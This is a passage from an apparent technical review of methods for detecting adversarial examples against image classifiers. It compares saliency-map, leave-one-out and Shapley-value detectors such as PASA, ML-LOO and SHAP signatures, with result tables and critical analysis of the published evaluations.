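| Map, θ = 0.5 | VGG16 | 30.5 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Map, θ = 0.5 | ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 83.3 | 77.2 |
| Brightness only | VGG16 | 6.3 | 82.8 | 63.8 |
| Brightness and map, θ = 0.1 | VGG16 | 6.3 | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| Brightness only | ResNet-50 | 7.4 | 88.2 | 68.5 |
| Brightness and map, θ = 0.1 | ResNet-50 | 6.4 | 89.2 | 72.8 |

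The saliency map contributes little to this method. With a strong overlay on ResNet-50, the method flagged 77.2% of C&W images and 76.3% of clean ones, which is hardly better than flagging three quarters of all images at random. Subtracting the average brightness accounted for most of the detections. Adding the map caught 4 to 6 more C&W images and at most one more FGSM image per hundred of each.

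Ye and colleagues also compared their method with feature squeezing, an older detector that simplifies an image (by smoothing it, say, or using fewer colours) and measures how much the prediction changes. On VGG16, feature squeezing caught 91.5% of C&W images, against 69.6% for the method using brightness and the saliency map together, but it raised more than three times as many false alarms. On FGSM, it caught fewer adversarial images and raised more false alarms. Ye and colleagues conclude that their method is more general. That seems fair for FGSM, but for C&W we would need to compare the two methods at the same false positive rate.

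### Learning what clean maps look like

Another option is to learn the normal range of saliency maps and flag whatever falls outside it. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, do this with autoencoders, as Wójcik and colleagues did for activations:

1. Compute the gradient map of every clean training image and sort the maps by predicted class.
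2. Train one autoencoder per class to compress each map of 784 pixels to 64 numbers and rebuild it.
3. For a new image, compute the map and pass it to the autoencoder for the predicted class.
4. Flag the image if the reconstruction error is above that class's threshold.

Using a separate autoencoder for each digit makes sense because the gradient map of a 3 looks very different from that of a 7. An attacked 7 that the model labels as a 3 goes to the autoencoder for 3s, which was not trained to reconstruct such a map.

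On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the average AUC over the ten classes was 0.958 against FGSM and 0.994 against both PGD and the momentum iterative method, a variant of FGSM that accumulates its direction over many steps. With half the budget, the average stayed above 0.95 for FGSM and above 0.97 for the other two. The detector used the same ten autoencoders for every attack.

Ko and Lim also compared their method's detection accuracy with published results for other methods. Their method reached 92% against FGSM at a budget of 0.1, compared with 78% for Feinman and colleagues' density and uncertainty scores, 80% for LID and 95% for a method based on noise reduction. The figures for the other methods come from another group's benchmark, and some are for BIM instead of PGD, so small differences mean little.

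The larger problem is that Ko and Lim's test was narrow. They used only MNIST, where every image is a centred white shape on black and the saliency maps of clean images have little room to vary. They also left out the C&W and DeepFool attacks. In Wójcik and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, autoencoders trained only on clean images did worst on these two attacks.

Wang and Gong (2021), in *Adversarial example detection based on saliency map features*, computed saliency at several hidden layers and found that the maps of clean and attacked images differed more at each deeper layer, much as activations do. They didn't normalise the maps to a common range. Normalising makes a map easier to look at but discards the overall size of the gradients, which may itself be a sign of an attack. A detector built on these multilayer features caught gradient-based, optimisation-based and black-box attacks about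 as well as leading methods of the time.

### Adding noise and watching the map move

PASA, the detector that Bhusal and colleagues built, doesn't judge a map on its own. It adds random noise to the image and measures how far the classifier's raw scores and the integrated-gradients map move. With x′ for the noisy copy and Z for the vector of raw scores, the two measurements are

δ₁ = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁ and δ₂ = ‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖₁,

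where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The thresholds come from 5,000 clean images. PASA flags an image if either measurement falls on the wrong side of its threshold, although one passage of the paper describes a rule that would require both.

Whether a large or small response to noise indicates an attack depends on the dataset. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise, it affected attacked images more than clean ones on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They suggest that clean colour photographs lie close to the borders between classes, so noise easily disturbs them, while an attack moves an image far into a region without training data, where added noise has little effect. Consistent with this, noise affected attacked CIFAR-10 images even less when the attack was stronger.

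This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region, but it fits Ma and colleagues' results with dropout, where the most thoroughly attacked images had the steadiest answers. Evidently, neither high nor low instability is a reliable sign of an attack, so a detector that measures instability has to be set in advance to flag one or the other.

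PASA's average AUC below covers 14 attack settings: FGSM, PGD and BIM at four budgets from 8/255 to 64/255, plus C&W and an automated version of PGD at 0.15. The best rival is the detector with the highest average AUC among four others, none of which were trained on attacked images. The last column is the share of C&W images detected at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

| Dataset and network | PASA, average | Best rival, average | PGD, 8/255 | BIM, 8/255 | C&W | C&W caught |
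|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 34.5% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 45.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 75.2% |

PASA clearly outperformed the other detectors on ImageNet, which averaged no better than chance. But the averages overstate PASA's performance, because 11 of the 14 settings allow changes of 16/255 or more, and the largest allows changes of a quarter of the full brightness range.

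The gap between PGD and BIM is more worrying. The two attacks are nearly identical, yet on ImageNet with ResNet, PASA's AUC was 0.97 for PGD and 0.37 for BIM at the same budget. Bhusal and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps and BIM for only 10. Perhaps the shorter attack leaves images nearer the decision boundary, where they react to noise as clean images do. If so, an attacker could evade PASA by stopping early, even without knowing that the detector exists.

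PASA also detects small L2 changes poorly. Against an L2 version of PGD on CIFAR-10 with ResNet, its AUC was 0.59, and the other detectors scored lower, from 0.38 to 0.55. Bhusal and colleagues say that integrated gradients may not capture such subtle changes. They attribute the weak MNIST results to low resolution, which gives the map fewer pixels to vary over. Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, since PASA detected FGSM and PGD on the same digits almost perfectly.

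The one test outside images used CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of network traffic, and a small neural network that separated malicious from harmless traffic with 99% accuracy. PASA's AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 across five attacks, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for a detector based on the spread of attributions. However, the attacks changed the numbers that summarise each connection, and Bhusal and colleagues warn that the altered numbers might not correspond to any real traffic.

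On ImageNet, combining the scores with the saliency map worked much better than using either alone. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, the map alone was almost as good as the combination, while with VGG the scores worked better than the map.

### Whether a detector needs attacked images

Ko and Lim, as well as Bhusal and colleagues, didn't want their detectors to depend on which attacks were in a training set, so their detectors learn from clean images only. They call these detectors unsupervised.

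The label is only partly accurate for PASA. Its thresholds come from clean images, but Bhusal and colleagues chose the amount of noise by trying increasing amounts on a validation set that included attacked images and keeping the one that detected them best. The chosen amounts differ by a factor of 700 between network traffic and ImageNet, so someone setting up PASA for new data would probably need some attacks to tune it on. Ye and colleagues also found the best overlay strength for their method by testing on attacked images.

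Detection still depended on the attack when the detector was trained only on clean images. PASA's AUC on ImageNet ranged from 0.37 to 0.98 across attacks on the same network. Zhang and colleagues' supervised detector varied less on its ImageNet subset, but it had seen each attack during training, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Neither group trained the same detector both with and without adversarial images, as Wójcik and colleagues did for activations.

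### Whether an odd map means an attack

All of these designs treat an odd map, or a map that reacts oddly to noise, as evidence that the answer is wrong. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2017 by changing an image too slightly for anyone to notice, which distorted its saliency map but left the predicted class the same. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), which recounts this work, describes an ordinary attack as pushing an image across the border between two classes, and an attack on the explanation as sliding the image along that border without crossing it.

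In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) altered ImageNet photographs to change their saliency maps but not their labels. They measured the change in each map by summing the absolute changes over all pixels and dividing by the size of the original map. At one moderate setting, the gradient maps of a vision transformer changed by 85% on average, while its confidence in the predicted class moved by 2.1 percentage points. For a ResNet, the figures were 69% and 3.3 points.

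Pesce and colleagues also added random noise as a comparison. It changed the maps by 49% on the transformer and 58% on the ResNet, while confidence moved by about a point. A noisy camera might therefore change a map considerably even without an attack.

Still, a map can change a lot without becoming unusual for a clean image. Pesce and colleagues compared each map with the original map of the same photograph, whereas a detector like Ko and Lim's compares it with the maps of clean images in general, which vary widely. The altered map would cause a false alarm only if it fell outside that range. The published tests don't show how often this happens, because neither Ko and Lim nor Bhusal and colleagues tested their detectors on images with a distorted map and a correct label, or on clean images that already contained noise.

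One reply to the objection is that the fragility comes from the model, not the saliency method. If the classifier's score changes direction sharply between two nearby images, an accurate map has to change too. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) makes this precise. If, near x, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d, then the rate at which the gradient map can change has a bound proportional to L. Intuitively, a gradient is a slope, so where no slope can exceed L, the map has little room to vary. The paper illustrates this with a small network whose output has a ridge. Two inputs on opposite sides of the ridge get quite different maps even if they are close together.

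According to *EvalAttAI* (2023), models trained to resist attacks generally have saliency maps that change less under small perturbations. Bhusal and colleagues show that in a single-layer network, for a given sample of noise, the integrated-gradients map changes roughly in proportion to the output. PASA relies on this connection and uses the map's sensitivity to noise as its signal.

Sometimes the saliency method itself is at fault, however. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) adds the same constant shift to every input of a network whose bias terms cancel the shift exactly. The outputs don't change, yet several saliency methods give different attributions. In an experiment with a hand-drawn cat, the researchers could even produce a deceptive map on purpose. The plain gradient isn't affected by the shift, because moving a function sideways doesn't change its slopes. Integrated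 gradients are affected because they measure distances from a fixed baseline, and the shift moves the image but not the baseline.

Pesce and colleagues' figures also complicate the reply. The transformer's confidence moved less than the ResNet's, but its gradient maps changed more. This doesn't contradict the bound, because a function's output can change little even where its slope is steep. For example, f(x) = 0.01 sin(1000x) never changes by more than 0.02, but its slope swings between 10 and −10 as x moves by about 0.003. A gradient map of f would be accurate at every point, yet its sign would still flip between neighbouring inputs with nearly the same output.

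I think this is where the reply falls short as a defence of detection.

Even if every saliency map describes its model faithfully, an unusual map shows only that the model's score has an unusual slope at that input. Attacked, noisy and unfamiliar images can all produce such a slope, and a detector that uses only the map cannot tell them apart.

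## Detectors that measure the spread of leave-one-out scores

A gradient map estimates how the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. A leave-one-out score measures how the output changes when one pixel is masked and the image is run through the classifier again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early form of this method, in which the researchers slid a grey square over a photograph and watched the output to find out whether the classifier was using the object or its surroundings. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did something similar with text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), erasing words and single neurons.

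ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), the detector that Yang and colleagues built, ignores which pixels have high scores. It measures only how widely the scores vary.

### From masked pixels to a single number

Write f(x)_c for the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class c, and x₍ᵢ₎ for the image with pixel i set to 0. The leave-one-out score of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = f(x)_c − f(x₍ᵢ₎)_c.

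A negative score means that masking the pixel made the classifier more confident. The simplest version of the detector works like this:

1. Run the image through the classifier and note the predicted class and its probability.
2. Mask one pixel, run the image again and record the score. Restore the pixel and do the same for every other pixel.
3. Sort the scores and take the interquartile range, which is the value three quarters of the way up the list minus the value one quarter of the way up.
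4. Flag the image if the range is above a threshold.

Suppose that an image has only eight pixels, with these sorted scores before and after an attack:

- Clean: 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.30
- Attacked: −0.20, −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30

With the second and sixth values as the quartiles, the interquartile range is 0.02 − 0 = 0.02 for the clean image and 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20 for the attacked one, which is ten times as large. The standard deviation rises much less, from about 0.10 to 0.15, because the single score of 0.30 already makes it large for the clean image.

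Isolated high scores like that are normal. Al Bared and Nassar (2021) explain in *Segmentation Fault* that in a clean photograph, a few pixels on the object matter a lot and most background pixels hardly matter. The interquartile range leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so it grows only when many pixels start to matter. On real CIFAR-10 images, the choice of measure made less difference than in the example. Yang and colleagues found that the standard deviation also worked well, but the interquartile range had the highest AUC against all three attacks they compared. They also tried the spread of integrated gradients, which was a weaker signal than the spread of leave-one-out scores.

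Yang and colleagues call the wide spread "feature disagreement" and think it arises because attacks push images into an unstable region. There may also be a simpler explanation: if a classifier labels an attacked image of a dog as a ship, masking a pixel that supports "dog" would raise the probability of "ship", and masking a pixel that carries the attack would lower it, so the scores would spread in both directions. Al Bared and Nassar are wary of assuming that every attack has this effect.

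### High-confidence attacks and hidden layers

The one-number version fails when the classifier is very confident in the wrong answer, because the softmax function then turns a change in raw scores into a much smaller change in probability. With two classes whose raw scores differ by 1, the leading class has a probability of 0.73. If masking a pixel cuts the lead to 0.5, the probability falls to 0.62, and the pixel's score is 0.11. If the lead is 10 and masking the pixel cuts it to 9.5, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.99993, and the score is 0.00003. At a lead of 50, which the C&W attack targets when κ = 50, a computer would round both probabilities to 1, making the score 0. The range of scores then shrinks to almost nothing, and the attacked image looks at least as normal as a clean one.

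Yang and colleagues address this by also measuring the spread inside the network. An attacked image's activations move gradually towards the wrong class, so the researchers expect neurons in the middle layers to still show uncertainty that has disappeared from the output. These neurons also come before the softmax, which flattens the scores.

For a neuron n with activation fₙ(x), the score of pixel i is fₙ(x) − fₙ(x₍ᵢ₎). Let sₙ(x) be the interquartile range of these scores over all pixels. Logistic regression then combines the ranges of many neurons:

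P(adversarial) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ wₙ sₙ(x))).

The constant b and the weights wₙ come from training on clean and attacked images. The weights also correct for scale, since some neurons have much larger activations than others. A single pass of each masked image through the network gives the activations of every neuron, so the extra layers need no extra queries. But the multi-layer version needs attacked images for training, while the one-number version needs them at most to set its threshold. The learned weights are also specific to one network.

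### Results on known attacks

For each attack, Yang and colleagues made 2,000 adversarial images from test images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They trained the detectors on 1,000 of these and their 1,000 clean originals, then tested on the remaining 1,000 and their originals. The rivals were density with dropout uncertainty, LID and Mahalanobis distance. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet, with the share of attacked images that ML-LOO caught at a 1% false positive rate:

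| Attack | Density and uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO | ML-LOO, caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.623 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.995 | 86% |
| DeepFool | 0.618 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 89% |
| Boundary | 0.676 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 92% |
| JSMA | 0.614 | 0.986 | 0.941 | 0.981 | 46% |
| PGD | 0.834 | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.999 | 96% |
| FGSM | 0.673 | 0.972 | 0.770 | 0.997 | 82% |

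ML-LOO's AUC is only slightly higher than LID's, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 86% of C&W images, compared with 55% for LID.

That lead depends on the network. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, ML-LOO still caught 99% of PGD and FGSM images at the 1% rate, but it did worse than Mahalanobis distance on the other four attacks. It caught 33% of C&W images, compared with 48% for Mahalanobis distance, and 31% of Boundary Attack images, compared with 62%.

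The test also included no misclassified clean images, which are a likely source of false alarms. Such images caused many of the false alarms in Katzir and Elovici's test, and they often lie near a border between classes, where leave-one-out scores would probably spread widely too.

On MNIST, ML-LOO's AUC was 1.000 against all six attacks, possibly just because it detects that the background is no longer perfectly black. Masking sets a pixel to 0, which is already the value of the black background, so every background pixel in a clean digit scores exactly 0 at every neuron. When more than three quarters of the pixels are black, as in most MNIST digits, both quartiles are 0 and so is the interquartile range. An attack that turns the background faintly grey gives those pixels non-zero scores. This explanation fits JSMA less well, since JSMA changes only a few pixels.

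### Changing the confidence or the attack

To test the multi-layer version on confident attacks, Yang and colleagues trained all four detectors on C&W images with κ drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. They then tested them on new images with mixed, low (κ = 0) and high (κ = 50) confidence. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet design:

| Test images | Density and uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO | ML-LOO, caught at 5% |
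|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed confidence | 0.620 | 0.649 | 0.640 | 0.840 | 42% |
| Low confidence | 0.623 | 0.445 | 0.641 | 0.711 | 21% |
| High confidence | 0.829 | 0.816 | 0.966 | 0.988 | 94% |

ML-LOO did best in every row, and hidden layers evidently help with high-confidence attacks. ML-LOO's low score on the low-confidence attacks is surprising, because leave-one-out scores should suit those images best. They appear to be the same images as in the main C&W test, since the density and uncertainty detector has identical results on both, including its detection rates at three false positive rates. If so, changing only the training images cut ML-LOO's AUC from 0.995 to 0.711.

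Logistic regression may be part of the problem, because it gives each neuron a single weight, which can't flag both unusually wide and unusually narrow ranges. Low-confidence attacks tend to make the range at the output unusually wide, while high-confidence attacks make it unusually narrow.

The same thing happened with PGD, where Yang and colleagues varied the budget instead. A detector trained on budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 had an AUC of 0.996 on images with a budget of 0.03 (nearly 8/255), but only 0.767 at 0.005 (just over 1/255).

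They also tested whether ML-LOO transfers across attacks by training it on C&W images alone. Its AUC was 0.994 on the Boundary Attack, 0.992 on DeepFool and 0.984 on JSMA, but 0.879 on PGD and 0.796 on FGSM. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 4% of FGSM images, compared with 82% when trained on FGSM images.

Yang and colleagues take the good results as a sign that different attacks share some features. I think the most likely one is closeness to the decision boundary. C&W at low confidence, DeepFool, JSMA and the Boundary Attack all tend to produce images near it, while FGSM and PGD aren't designed to.

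The researchers then attacked their own detector, ML-LOO, using their knowledge of how it worked. The attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on 36% of CIFAR-10 images, and the mean L2 size of the successful changes rose from 0.31 to 1.07. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, a change of 1.07 is about 5/255 per value, which would still be hard to see. The 36% comes from a single attack written by the detector's designers, so a better attack might succeed more often.

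### Other ways to measure spread

A recent detector keeps the masking but replaces the interquartile range with entropy. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, slide a small dark square over the image, compute the entropy of the class probabilities at each position, and take the average:

H(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ ),

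where n is the number of positions and pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j with the square at position i. They flag the image if H is above a threshold, by default 0.1.

H depends on both the effect of masking and how unsure the classifier is, while leave-one-out scores measure only the effect of masking. If a classifier gave two classes 60% and 40% wherever the square was, every leave-one-out score would be 0, but H would be 0.97, almost ten times the threshold. A classifier that is often unsure about clean images will therefore cause many false alarms. Li, Xu and colleagues found that detection got worse on a weaker classifier. With a 7 by 7 square and a ResNet-18 that was 96% accurate, detection accuracy across ten attacks ranged from 62.5% to 96%. With a version that was 81% accurate, it ranged from 52% to 78%, where guessing would give 50%.

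The results for each attack fit the border explanation. With the better classifier, accuracy was 96% on JSMA and 90% on DeepFool, but 76% on PGD and 62.5% on BIM. For BIM, the published precision and recall imply that the detector flagged 81% of attacked images and 56% of clean ones. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result. BIM and PGD images had entropies close to those of clean images. The researchers suggest that an attack can remove so many features of the original class, and add so many of the new one, that masking doesn't change the classifier's wrong answer. Ma and colleagues, and later Bhusal and colleagues, had seen wrong answers stay similarly stable under dropout and added noise.

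The interquartile range and the average entropy also discard location. Shuffling the leave-one-out scores around the image, for example, would not change their range. *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps* (2022) describes a statistic that keeps some information about location. The method takes a map of the regions that the network responds to, divides it into patches, computes the entropy of the grey levels in each patch, and averages the results. It uses patches because attacked images seemed to make the network draw on a broader region of the picture.

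### The cost of one query per pixel

A gradient map takes a single backward pass, but leave-one-out scores take one forward pass per pixel. That is 784 passes for an MNIST digit and 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 image, or 3,072 if each colour value counts as a separate feature. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest scoring a random sample of pixels instead.

Al Bared and Nassar rebuilt ML-LOO for a small CIFAR-10 network and tried masking groups of pixels. Their best method divides the image into segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, then blacks out one segment at a time. The table gives the detector's AUC and the time to process 128 images on one graphics processor, both using about 4,000 neurons. It lists the number of segments requested, but the actual number was usually lower.

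| What is masked | Time | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel | 82 s | 0.871 | 0.806 | 0.763 | 0.984 |
| 128 segments | 10 s | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.831 | 0.946 |
| 64 segments | 5 s | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.941 |
| 32 segments | 3 s | 0.864 | 0.755 | 0.805 | 0.923 |

With 64 segments, the detector ran 16 times faster and lost little accuracy except against C&W. The apparent gain on DeepFool is probably noise, because another run of the pixel-by-pixel version in the same paper had an AUC of 0.836.

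The first row is also an independent test of ML-LOO, and except for C&W, its results are well below the AUCs of 0.994 to 0.999 that Yang and colleagues reported for the same attacks. But Al Bared and Nassar mixed three attack budgets, used a different classifier, and took the absolute value of each score, which removes the distinction between pixels that support the predicted class and pixels that oppose it. In the eight-pixel example, taking absolute values would cut the attacked image's range from 0.20 to 0.15. Some of their attacks also failed to fool the classifier. At the smallest budget, it still labelled 41% of the FGSM images in a sample batch correctly, and if those images stayed in the test, they would have lowered the AUC.

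Bhusal and colleagues object that ML-LOO needs a separate detector for each attack and resource-intensive attributions from hidden layers. The weak transfer from C&W to FGSM supports the first objection. On the second, Al Bared and Nassar found that using hidden layers mostly takes more memory. Going from one output to about 4,000 neurons added only about two seconds per batch, but the stored scores grew from about half a megabyte to two gigabytes.

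Larger images take longer to score. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Masking every pixel would take about half a minute per photograph, even if each pass took no longer than in Al Bared and Nassar's test. Masking segments instead should save the most time on larger images, but Al Bared and Nassar left higher resolutions to future work.

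## Detectors that read Shapley values

Leave-one-out scores can mislead when features are redundant. Suppose that either of two pixels is enough to raise a model's output from 0 to 1. Masking only one of them changes nothing, so both get a leave-one-out score of 0. Shapley values average each pixel's contribution over every order in which the pixels can be added. Each pixel contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so each gets a Shapley value of ½.

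### From the formula to DeepSHAP

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where v(S) is what a group of players S can earn together. For an image, the players are the pixels. In the version that *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) sets out, v(S) is the raw score of one chosen class when the pixels in S keep their values and a fixed baseline replaces the rest. The class stays the same throughout, even if the classifier would give a masked image some other label. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

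φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the share of the n! possible feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. The second bracket is the change in value when i is added to S. A leave-one-out score is the second bracket when S contains every feature except i.

The Shapley values of all the features add up to the score with every feature present minus the score with none. This property, called efficiency, is the same as the completeness of integrated gradients. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have efficiency and two other properties: a missing feature gets 0, and a feature's value never falls if the model changes so that the feature adds at least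 as much to every group of other features.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every subset of the features, and 64 neurons have about 18 billion billion subsets. DeepSHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks. It runs the network on the image and on a baseline, then divides the change in each neuron's output by the change in that neuron's input. It multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, much as a gradient calculation multiplies slopes. If the input to a ReLU neuron is −1 on the baseline and 3 on the image, its output goes from 0 to 3 and the ratio is ¾, while the slope at the image is 1.

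DeepSHAP's attributions still sum to the change in output, a property called efficiency, but they can divide the credit differently from exact Shapley values. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a − b), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), so its output rises from 0 to 2. If a changes first, it adds 3 and b then subtracts 1. If b changes first, it adds nothing and a then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives exact Shapley values of 2.5 for a and −0.5 for b, while DeepSHAP gives 3 and −1.

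Lundberg and Lee's original version used one baseline, the average of the background data. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that one should instead compute the values against each background example separately and average the results. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) showed on CIFAR-10 that dark pixels got almost no credit when the only baseline was an all-black image, even where they clearly belonged to the object, because they hardly differed from the baseline. They got a large share when 1,000 random training images were used as baselines.

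For a weighted sum, none of these complications arise. Suppose that a class score is 2a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two neurons. The background is (1, 1), which scores 1, and the input is (3, 0), which scores 6. Changing the first neuron from 1 to 3 adds 4, and changing the second from 1 to 0 adds 1, whichever comes first. The Shapley values are 4 and 1, and they add up to the rise of 5. The second neuron has a positive value although its activation is 0, because it counts against the class and is less active than in the background. In general, the value of neuron i is its weight times its deviation from the background average:

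φᵢ = wᵢ (aᵢ − āᵢ).

### SHAP signatures

Fidel and colleagues use the neurons of the penultimate layer as the players. They chose this layer because its neurons represent higher-level features than pixels do. Their detector works like this:

1. Build a collection of clean and attacked images. For each attacked image, pick a clean image, an attack, a norm, the attack's settings and a wrong target class at random. Keep the result only if the classifier predicts the target class.
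2. For each image, use DeepSHAP to compute how much every penultimate neuron contributes to every class, not just the predicted one.
3. Join these values into one long list, called the signature. It has 640 numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 1,280 for the MNIST classifier, whose penultimate layer is twice as large.
4. Train a small network, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 16 neurons, to tell clean signatures from attacked ones.

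In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat. The signatures of clean cars had five distinctive neurons, most of which supported "automobile" and "truck". The attacked car's signature kept two of these neurons and gained part of a pattern common to clean cats. When Fidel and colleagues compressed all the CIFAR-10 signatures to two dimensions, the clean images formed ten clusters, one per class, and the attacked images formed a separate cluster.

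To test the detector on unknown attacks, they left one attack at a time out of training and tested on it. These are the overall results:

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | AUC, known attacks | AUC, held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 0.966 | 0.965 |
| MNIST | 99.3% | 0.967 | 0.973 |

Leaving an attack out of training made almost no difference. That looks much better than the transfer results for most activation-based detectors, but the test was easier than it sounds. Each held-out attack was one algorithm with one norm, so the training set could still include the L∞ version of an algorithm when its L2 version was left out. BIM and PGD also counted as separate attacks, though they are nearly identical. A harder test would leave out whole families of attacks, as Eniser and colleagues did with RAID.

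The detector caught most attacks at a high rate, but its false positive rate was 5%, which is too high where attacks are rare. The researchers did not test it on other kinds of data, with other classifiers, or against attacks designed to fool it, and left these tests to future work. They expected such attacks to be difficult because, they wrote, the computation of SHAP values is not differentiable.

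### What the signature adds to the activations

Once the classifier's weights and the background set are fixed, the 640-number signature depends only on the 64 penultimate activations, so it can't contain any information about an attack that the activations lack.

Activations are also computed from the pixels and add no information to them, yet they are a better starting point for a detector than raw pixels because processing can make a pattern easier to learn. However, dozens of learned layers separate the pixels from the penultimate activations, but only the last layer separates those activations from the class scores.

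If the signature explains the raw class scores, the extra processing is tiny. The value of neuron i for class c is then

φᵢ,c = wᵢ,c (aᵢ − āᵢ),

so the ten values for each neuron are one deviation multiplied by ten fixed weights. A detector's first layer adds up weighted inputs, and a weighted sum of the 640 values is always also a weighted sum of the 64 deviations. The same detector network could therefore compute exactly the same functions from the activations alone. Changing the background would only shift every image's signature by the same constant, which the network's bias terms could absorb.

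Any advantage would have to come from training. Under plain gradient descent, the signature makes the detector learn faster from neurons with large weights into the class scores. If all ten weights of a neuron are twice as large, the detector's reliance on that neuron changes four times as fast. This might help when training data are scarce, since it steers the detector towards the neurons that most affect the answer. Rescaling the activations could have a similar effect.

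Fidel and colleagues' notation suggests that they explained the softmax probabilities instead. The relation is then no longer linear, because the effect of one neuron on a probability depends on all the others. A signature of this kind wouldn't contain new information, but it could make some patterns easier for a small network to learn, much as the product of two measurements can help a linear classifier.

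Fidel and colleagues didn't train the same network once on activations and once on signatures from the same images, which would have tested directly whether signatures work better. They listed published results for earlier detectors, including several based on activations, but those results came from different classifiers and attacks. For example, Katzir and Elovici's AUC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 was for C&W alone, so the gap between it and the Shapley detector's 0.966 is little evidence that Shapley values work better.

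Lin's (2023) master's thesis, *DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection*, comes closer to comparing Shapley values with activations. Lin tested detectors based on SHAP signatures from the best single layer and a detector based on activations, using three datasets. Lin describes both approaches as lightweight yet effective, and recommends using activations to reduce computation. This fits the argument that activations contain the same information, but Lin used SHAP values to decide which neurons to read. Shapley values might therefore be useful for choosing neurons even if a detector doesn't need them for each new image.

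Averaging over the orders in which neurons are added may not help. For raw scores in the last layer, a neuron adds the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value equals a leave-one-out score that replaces the neuron with its background average. Where the order matters, averaging can help or hurt. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, studied the related problem of finding which sensor in a group gives abnormal readings. They proved that when the readings are independent, one fixed term of the Shapley sum gives the same probability of error as the whole sum.

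When only the second of two dependent sensors was abnormal, the full Shapley test could wrongly flag the first almost every time if the anomaly was large enough. With the single term, that error stayed reasonably rare. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) adds a proof that, for strongly correlated pairs of sensors, the full value is worse than the single term in some cases and better in others, depending on the sign of the correlation. Neurons in one layer are usually correlated too, so there is no general reason in the theory to prefer Shapley values for them. However, detecting image attacks is a different task, because a detector only has to determine whether an input is abnormal, not which part of it is.

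### Critical neurons instead of values

Signatures from earlier layers can include traces of an attack that have disappeared by the penultimate layer. Lin and Yu (2023), in *DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection*, computed the contributions of neurons layer by layer in a CIFAR-10 classifier, and detection improved as they added layers. One would expect the same from activations, since Ma and colleagues and Wójcik and colleagues also combined several layers, so the improvement doesn't show that Shapley values are the better signal.

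Training a detector on all those values takes a lot of computation, so Lin and Yu reduced them to a bitmap, which is the detector's only input. They used the SHAP values to pick out the critical neurons, then recorded a 1 for each critical neuron and a 0 for every other.

The bitmap detected attacks more accurately than the SHAP values of one or a few layers, and about as accurately as those of all layers, with far fewer computing resources. Most of the useful signal therefore seems to be in which neurons matter, rather than exactly how much they matter. RAID's success with randomly chosen neurons suggests that a bitmap of the most active neurons might work just as well.

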